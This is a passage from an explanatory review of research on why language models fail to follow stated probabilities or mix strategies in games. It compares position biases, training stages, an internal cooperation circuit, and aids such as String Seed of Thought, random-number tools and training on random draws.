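The order of the options strongly affected the models' choices. In 1,000 games for each order, GPT-4o chose rock 43 percent of the time when the prompt listed the moves as "rock, paper, scissors" and 92 percent when it listed them as "scissors, rock, paper". Eleven of the 20 models in Guo and colleagues' experiment preferred rock in all six orders, but others chose based on position. GPT-4.5 tended to choose whatever beat the first move listed, apparently treating that move as the opponent's likely choice. When the options were meaningless strings, o1 and DeepSeek-R1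 favored the first, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 favored the middle one. DeepSeek-V3 chose the third of five strings 90 percent of the time.

Both biases are real, but they mostly determine which option a model settles on, not why it settles on one. In *Failure to Mix*, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" in 98 percent of replies at even odds. The researchers then lowered the stated probability of the first word in each of 11 such pairs to 49 percent, and Gemini chose the other word every time. Since one percentage point was enough to overturn the preference, it was only a tiebreaker. Position had a similar effect on most of Foster's models when they played as Row. They took the first-listed option at $k=2$, where the game favors neither move, but chose Top regardless of its position once the prize was large. Removing such biases would change how a model breaks ties, but it wouldn't enable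 the model to follow 60/40 odds.

### The effect of training

*Failure to Mix* blames reinforcement learning on problems with a single correct answer, which rewards a model for always giving its best guess. The idea is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. Jang and colleagues came closer by measuring OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training:

| Stage | Average distance from the target |
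|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferred answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

*Failure to Mix* suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable answers may be the cause, but that stage added the least to the problem, most of which was already present. However, each version builds on the one before, so the figures don't show what reinforcement learning would do by itself. Mistral 7B also got worse with tuning, from 0.20 to 0.45, although its developers describe the tuning as training on example answers, without reinforcement learning. Base models were unreliable too, and all three that Jang and colleagues compared with tuned versions failed on both five-option targets. Tuning seems to make an existing weakness much worse.

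### Looking inside the network

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) looked for a cause in the network's internal computations. Their main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always gives a player more, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. When they answered without reasoning, Llama-3-70B and two large Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round. The much smaller Llama-3-8B nearly always defected.

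A network processes text in layers, and the researchers translated the state after each layer into the answer the network would give if processing stopped there. For the first three quarters of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, "Defect" was the more likely answer. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.95 near the end and fell to 0.39 at the last layer. The researchers could move this probability from 0 to 0.93 by adjusting one component of the network's state at a single layer. The late rise depended on the words themselves and disappeared when the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square". With the new names, the large models' cooperation rate also dropped from 100 percent to between 36 and 52 percent.

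Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also argue that the size of the last layer's correction matches how the models play when they reason. Their results contradict this for Llama-3-70B. Its internal probability of cooperating ended at 0.82, the highest of the three models they compared, yet it defected almost every time when it reasoned.

Even the good evidence concerns a different failure, because the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is a fixed move and doesn't require a model to mix. The same adjustment had no reliable effect in matching pennies. The failure in the prisoner's dilemma also seems to have a different origin, because the tendency to cooperate was stronger in the base model than in the tuned one, whereas tuning made random draws worse.

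In matching pennies, the prompt gave the 50/50 equilibrium, and the three larger models matched it closely by alternating. At a temperature of zero, the first player won all 50 rounds when Llama-3-70B or Qwen2.5-72B played against a copy of itself. Models can't mix at a temperature of zero, but they still alternated much of the time at 0.7. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found that no model came close to equilibrium in 12 randomly generated games with neutral labels and only a mixed equilibrium. For mixed equilibria, this counts against their conclusion that models have the competence to play equilibria and that certain words suppress it.

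### Reasoning that ends in one move

The replies that Foster read suggest another cause, that a model reasons towards a single answer and finds grounds for it even when no move is better. A business game in *Failure to Mix* shows the same problem. A startup earns \$10 million if it makes a luxury product and its rival makes an affordable one, \$15 million the other way round, and nothing if the two products match. Against a rival who wants to ruin it, the startup should choose luxury with probability 0.6, which guarantees an average of \$6 million. In a sample reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the rival would expect it to go for the \$15 million and would block that choice, so it picked luxury. A rival who anticipated this reasoning would make a luxury product too, and the startup would earn nothing.

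A model's written argument may not be the real cause of its choice, but we can compare choices directly in models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. In Foster's game at $k=8$, Qwen3.8 chose Top as Row in 65 percent of its immediate answers and in 99 percent after reasoning. For Nemotron, the share rose from 55 to 97 percent. Reasoning pushed these two models towards Top, but it can't be the only cause of such a strong preference, since Gemma 4 chose Top 97 percent of the time without it. The immediate answers weren't properly mixed either, because they depended heavily on the letters and their order.

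The same tendency to favor one move helps when the right answer is a single move. With reasoning, Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to almost always defecting, and defecting is the equilibrium. But in matching pennies, reasoning moved all three of the larger models in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment further from an even split.

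## Where a model can get its randomness

Foster's models followed stated odds almost perfectly once they could request random numbers. Besides providing a tool for this, a developer can raise the temperature, put a random number in the prompt, have the model write a random-looking string and compute its choice from that, or train the model on random draws. Each method corrects a different fault, so what it means for a model to pass the test depends on which method was used.

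### Higher temperature

A higher temperature weakens a model's preference for one answer, but it adds no information about the requested odds. Suppose a model's score for the likelier option is always 2 points higher, whatever odds the prompt specifies. At a temperature of about 2.4, the model chooses that option 70 percent of the time, so it would pass a test at 70/30 and fail at 60/40 and 90/10. Passing shows that the model can follow the requested odds only if it passes at many different odds with the same temperature.

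Researchers have not found such a setting. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature of Qwen3 models as high as 10, and the samples still failed the tests. The models also used the wrong format and produced enormous numbers more often. Baldelli and colleagues biased their comparison in favor of temperature by choosing the best setting for each prompt after seeing the results, but temperature still beat their own method, extra training, on only one of 12 models, the smallest Qwen3.

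### A string that the model writes itself

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) change the prompt instead. They instruct the model to write a complex random string, use the whole string to work out its choice, and then give the answer. The model decides how to turn the string into a choice.

Take a move in rock-paper-scissors. Every keyboard character has a standard numeric code, called its ASCII code. Suppose the model writes the string k7#Qz2. It adds up the codes:

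$$107+55+35+81+122+50=450.$$

It then divides the sum by 3, the number of moves, and keeps the remainder, which is 0. If 0 stands for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, the move is rock. If the last character had been 3 instead of 2, the sum would have been 451 and the remainder 1, so the move would have been paper.

DeepSeek-R1, the model that Misaki and Akiba studied most closely, wrote strings of about 45 characters on average. It tended to use this method when the odds were equal. For unequal odds, it often used a "rolling hash", which starts with $n=0$ and updates it for each character code $c$:

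$$n \leftarrow (256\,n + c) \bmod 100.$$

The result is a number from 0 to 99. In one reply, the odds were 30 percent heads and 70 percent tails, so the model assigned the numbers 0 to 29 to heads. Its string of 31 characters gave 29, and it answered heads. Unlike a sum, this calculation depends on the order of the characters.

If a model generates a string before answering, the string's randomness comes from dozens of token draws, whereas a model that answers directly must produce the right probabilities with only one or two.

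*Large Language Models Can Think and Act Probabilistically*, a 2025 workshop paper by Misaki and Akiba, presents a similar method called Random String Manipulation. It also has the model write a complex string and use arithmetic to turn it into an action. The same two researchers developed both methods, so the workshop results aren't independent support.

### Why biased characters can give a fair remainder

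The characters don't have to be uniformly random. For a coin flip, it only matters whether the sum is odd or even. Suppose 70 percent of the characters a model writes have odd codes. With one character, the chance of an odd sum is 20 percentage points too high. With two characters, the sum is even if both codes are odd or both are even, which has probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$, so the error falls to 8 points. Each further character multiplies the error by 0.4, so after ten characters it is about 0.005 points.

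Misaki and Akiba prove a general version. Let $M$ be the number of options, and assume for simplicity that it is a prime number. Let $d_i$ be the total variation distance between the remainder of the $i$-th character's code and a uniform choice. If the $n$ characters are independent, the distance between the final remainder and a uniform choice is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n}2d_i.$$

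This limit shrinks quickly as the string gets longer if most of the $d_i$ are well below 1/2. To produce unequal odds, the model can divide a larger range of equally likely numbers in the right proportions, as R1 did with 0 to 99.

Independence is a strong assumption, because each character a model writes can depend on the earlier ones. A second theorem allows this dependence, provided that every character always has some minimum probability. The theorem applies when someone picks the calculation at random from a suitable family of hash functions, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular calculation chosen by a model will work.

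Misaki and Akiba also checked 5,000 of R1's strings and found that characters up to three places apart were close to independent. That check can miss a model that always uses the same characters in a different order. The sum of the characters would never change, so the model would make the same move every time. But with 32 characters, half of them odd, neighboring characters would still look about as independent as R1's did.

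R1's strings show a hint of this. The two that the paper prints for coin flips contain the same seven symbols, and neither string repeats a character. A string of 32 truly random keyboard characters would have no repeats only about once in 400 attempts. The strings must still vary enough in other ways, because R1's choices came close to the target odds.

### Five models and five sets of odds

Misaki and Akiba tested five models from 2024 and 2025, using ten batches of 100 separate calls for each set of odds. The comparison prompt also asked the model to reason before answering, so the main difference was the string. They measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The table shows the average error, multiplied by 1,000, without the string and then with it. On this scale, a model scores 117 if it always picks an option that it should pick 70 percent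 of the time.

| Model | 50/50 | 30/70 | Three equal options | 10/20/70 | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 111 → 3.5 | 136 → 15 | 117 → 16 | 297 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 16 → 4.4 | 117 → 9.6 | 61 → 7.1 | 113 → 9.8 | 290 → 34 |
| o4-mini | 3.3 → 0.9 | 86 → 13 | 67 → 10 | 116 → 17 | 62 → 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.4 → 3.4 | 110 → 2.5 | 105 → 1.8 | 109 → 1.3 | 261 → 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 → 3.0 | 70 → 1.5 | 106 → 5.0 | 50 → 4.3 | 138 → 18 |
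| Pseudo-random generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 14 |

In the last task, one option had a probability of 36 percent and the other eight had 8 percent each. The generator's error isn't zero because 100 draws rarely match the odds exactly.

The string cut the error by at least half in 24 of the 25 cases. QwQ-32B and R1, which both reason at length, came close to the generator's error. The other three models improved greatly, but their error mostly stayed well above the generator's. With nine options, GPT-4o's total variation distance fell from 0.63 to 0.22, compared with 0.13 for the generator.

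Batches of 100 are too small to rule out a mild bias. A coin that landed heads 55 percent of the time would have an average distance from 50/50 of about 0.06 in such batches, close to the generator's 0.05.

GPT-4o's improvement seems to conflict with the results of Jang and colleagues, who guided the same model through a sampling algorithm and saw almost no benefit. The difference is probably due to how much randomness was available. GPT-4o usually picks 42 when it picks one "random" number, but a long string gives it many chances to vary.

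### When the string fails

Strings that are too short or too long work less well. Misaki and Akiba asked R1 for strings of different lengths in the task with nine options. With 8 characters, its distance from the target was 0.45, hardly better than the 0.46 without a string. The distance fell to 0.22 with 16 characters and 0.14 with 24, then rose to 0.26 when they asked for 128. They attribute the rise to arithmetic errors, which become more likely in longer calculations. Length alone can't explain the poor result at 8 characters, because eight truly random characters would be more than enough for choosing among nine options. R1's short strings must have been much less varied than truly random ones, or it converted them badly.

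A model can also ignore most of its string. QwQ-32B began 947 of 1,000 strings with the digit 7, whose character code is odd. In 50 replies, it based its coin flip only on the first character. Of these, 45 had strings that began with 7, and 43 of those came out tails. This shortcut raised the overall share of tails by about two percentage points because the model seldom used it. QwQ-32B's slightly higher error on the fair coin is small enough to be due to chance.

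Small models have more trouble with the calculation. For a fair coin, the string raised the error of Qwen3-1.7B from 21 to 107 on the scale in the table, roughly the change from a 70/30 split to a 91/9 split. Qwen3-4B also got worse on the fair coin and on three equal options, but improved on all the unequal odds. Training also matters, since a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reasoning training improved in all five tasks.

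### Matches against ten strong bots

Misaki and Akiba also tried the method in rock-paper-scissors. The opponents were ten programs from the "black belt" level of a public collection, all built to find patterns in an opponent's play. Each match had 100 games, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The programs were given every earlier move by both players, but the model was given none.

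With the string, the model's scores averaged close to zero, as they would for a player using the equilibrium mix. They were lower when the prompt told the model to play the equilibrium strategy and vary its moves but didn't ask for a string. The model lost consistently when the prompt let it choose freely.

The test was easier than the opponents' skill suggests, because the model saw no history. Every move was a fresh answer to the same prompt, so the programs had no link between moves to find. They could only detect which move came up too often. A player who chose rock 40 percent of the time and the other two moves equally would lose about 10 points per match to an opponent who always chose paper. With rock at 35 percent, the loss would be only 2.5 points, about the same as the standard error of an average over ten matches. The matches therefore show that the model's moves were roughly balanced,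 but not that it could stay unpredictable if it saw its own past moves.

### Random numbers from outside

A tester can also put the random number in the prompt, so the model only has to convert it into a choice. In one example from Gu's team, the prompt supplied the number 0.639 and asked for a random choice from seven colors. Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by 7, rounded down to 4 and took the color at that position, counting from zero.

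Gu's team found that Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could choose random digits this way, but models needed at least 8 billion to draw from a normal distribution. All four models that passed the digit test had the same p-value, 0.23, probably because they all converted the same supplied numbers correctly. If so, the p-value describes those numbers and not the models.

Models can even work out the output of a random number generator without running the code. Given the code and a starting value (a "seed"), Qwen3-8B produced the correct digit 97.5 percent of the time. But when the models had to choose the seed themselves, they picked some seeds more often than others, which made their outputs biased again.

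R1 also improved when Misaki and Akiba gave it a new random string for each call, though it did better with its own strings when the odds were unequal. They suggest that a model writes strings of a length and type that it can process easily.

A model that uses tools can avoid most of the arithmetic, but tools can fail in less obvious ways. When Gu's team let Gemini models write and run Python code, separate calls kept returning the same few numbers, probably because the software environment reset the generator to a fixed seed each time. Telling the models to seed the generator from the clock solved this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always do so. Even with clock seeding, calls made at almost the same moment could get similar seeds, and an opponent who knew the code and could guess the time might be able to reproduce the "random" choice.

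Gu's team recommend a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls, so that each request gets the next number in one long sequence. This would also use less computation than having a model work through the steps of a random number generator in its reasoning for every draw.

### Training on random draws

Training is the only one of these aids that changes the model. Baldelli's team trained 12 open-weight models, with reasoning switched off, to give one random number from a distribution named in the prompt. They trained on 24 types of distribution and tested on 12 others, including weighted coins and a curve with four peaks.

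They compared two kinds of training target. A soft target gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. A hard target is a single random draw, which the model learns to reproduce. If $q(v)$ is the correct probability of token $v$ and $\pi(v)$ is the model's, the two methods minimize

$$\text{soft: } \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)}, \qquad \text{hard: } -\log \pi(v) \text{ for the drawn } v.$$

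Averaged over many draws, the hard version equals the soft one plus a constant, so the same probabilities are best for both. Hard targets are noisier, and Baldelli's team used about ten times as many training steps for them. With the same number of steps, any difference between the methods was too small to detect.

The improvement carried over to distributions the models hadn't trained on. The team measured how far the sampled values were from where they should be, as a share of the range that contains the middle 90 percent of the target. On the 12 new types of distribution, the typical error of Qwen3-14B fell from 0.25 to 0.10 with soft targets and 0.12 with hard ones. Gemma 3 27B improved by almost the same amount. Both models are still less accurate than exact sampling, since 1,000 perfect draws from a normal distribution would have an error of about 0.01.

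Some of the gain also carried over to ordinary language. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3-14B originally answered Wednesday 80 percent of the time. After training, its most common answer still came up about 40 percent of the time, nearly three times as often as it should. When asked for a random city, Gemma 3 27B originally named one of just four cities 74 percent of the time. Training reduced the share of its four most common answers to 15 percent with soft targets and 24 percent with hard ones. The two Llama models, however, repeated themselves more after training.

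The clearest decline was in arithmetic. On a 100-question version of GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the average estimated score fell from 49 to 32 percent with soft targets and to 41 percent with hard ones. Under more lenient marking, it fell from 65 percent to 53 and 55 percent, respectively. The team suspect that training on short answers made the models less likely to reason at length. Average scores on two tests of common-sense reasoning rose slightly.

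Some models also got worse at following a format. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B always wrote multiple-choice questions in the requested form before training, but did so only 21 percent of the time after training with soft targets and 35 percent with hard ones.

Training beat String Seed of Thought on the 12 models that Baldelli's team compared. This is consistent with the string method's good results on QwQ-32B and R1, which are larger than any of those 12 and reason at length. The string method needs long reasoning, while a trained model answers directly.

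### What a pass with help shows

One possible objection is that passing with one of these aids shows skill at arithmetic or tool use, not calibration. The evidence partly supports this. Success with a supplied number depends on a model's size and reasoning, as one would expect of a calculation. And once a model has written that the remainder is 0 and that 0 means rock, it should give "rock" a probability of nearly 100 percent.

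The reply is that a user needs only outputs that follow the right distribution. If a random number generator can choose which shops a company audits, the company gains nothing from a model with well-calibrated token probabilities. Baldelli's team accept that this applies to their own method, since a pseudo-random generator is exact and uses less compute when someone can write the distribution down.

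Part of the disagreement is about what "calibration" means. Misaki and Akiba distinguish their method from calibration, which they describe as matching confidence to accuracy. A model that uses a string can still be calibrated to the context if we judge the whole reply, but not if we apply Lovering and colleagues' next-token standard.

If the tester wants to know what caused a pass, the source of the randomness matters:

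| Source | What the model still has to do | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | give each option the right relative score | if one setting works for many odds, token probabilities that need only rescaling |
| Its own string | vary the string and convert it correctly | enough randomness in its text, and the skill to use it |
| Random number in the prompt | convert the number | an understanding of the odds, and correct arithmetic |
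| Randomizer tool | call the tool and apply the result | the same, and a willingness to use the tool |
| Training | answer | calibrated probabilities for the kinds of prompt tested |

Passing a test with help also doesn't predict how a model will behave without it. Someone who uses a model to simulate customers may never mention probabilities, so the model has no instruction to write a string or call a tool. Baldelli's team argue for training on similar grounds, because a request for a random city doesn't list the options or their odds, which leaves an ordinary generator with nothing to draw from.

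String Seed of Thought can also make answers to open-ended prompts more varied. On 100 such prompts, R1 gave 6.2 different answers in eight attempts with this method, compared with 4.7 when the prompt only asked it to vary its answers. But most of these prompts have no correct distribution, so the result isn't evidence of calibration.
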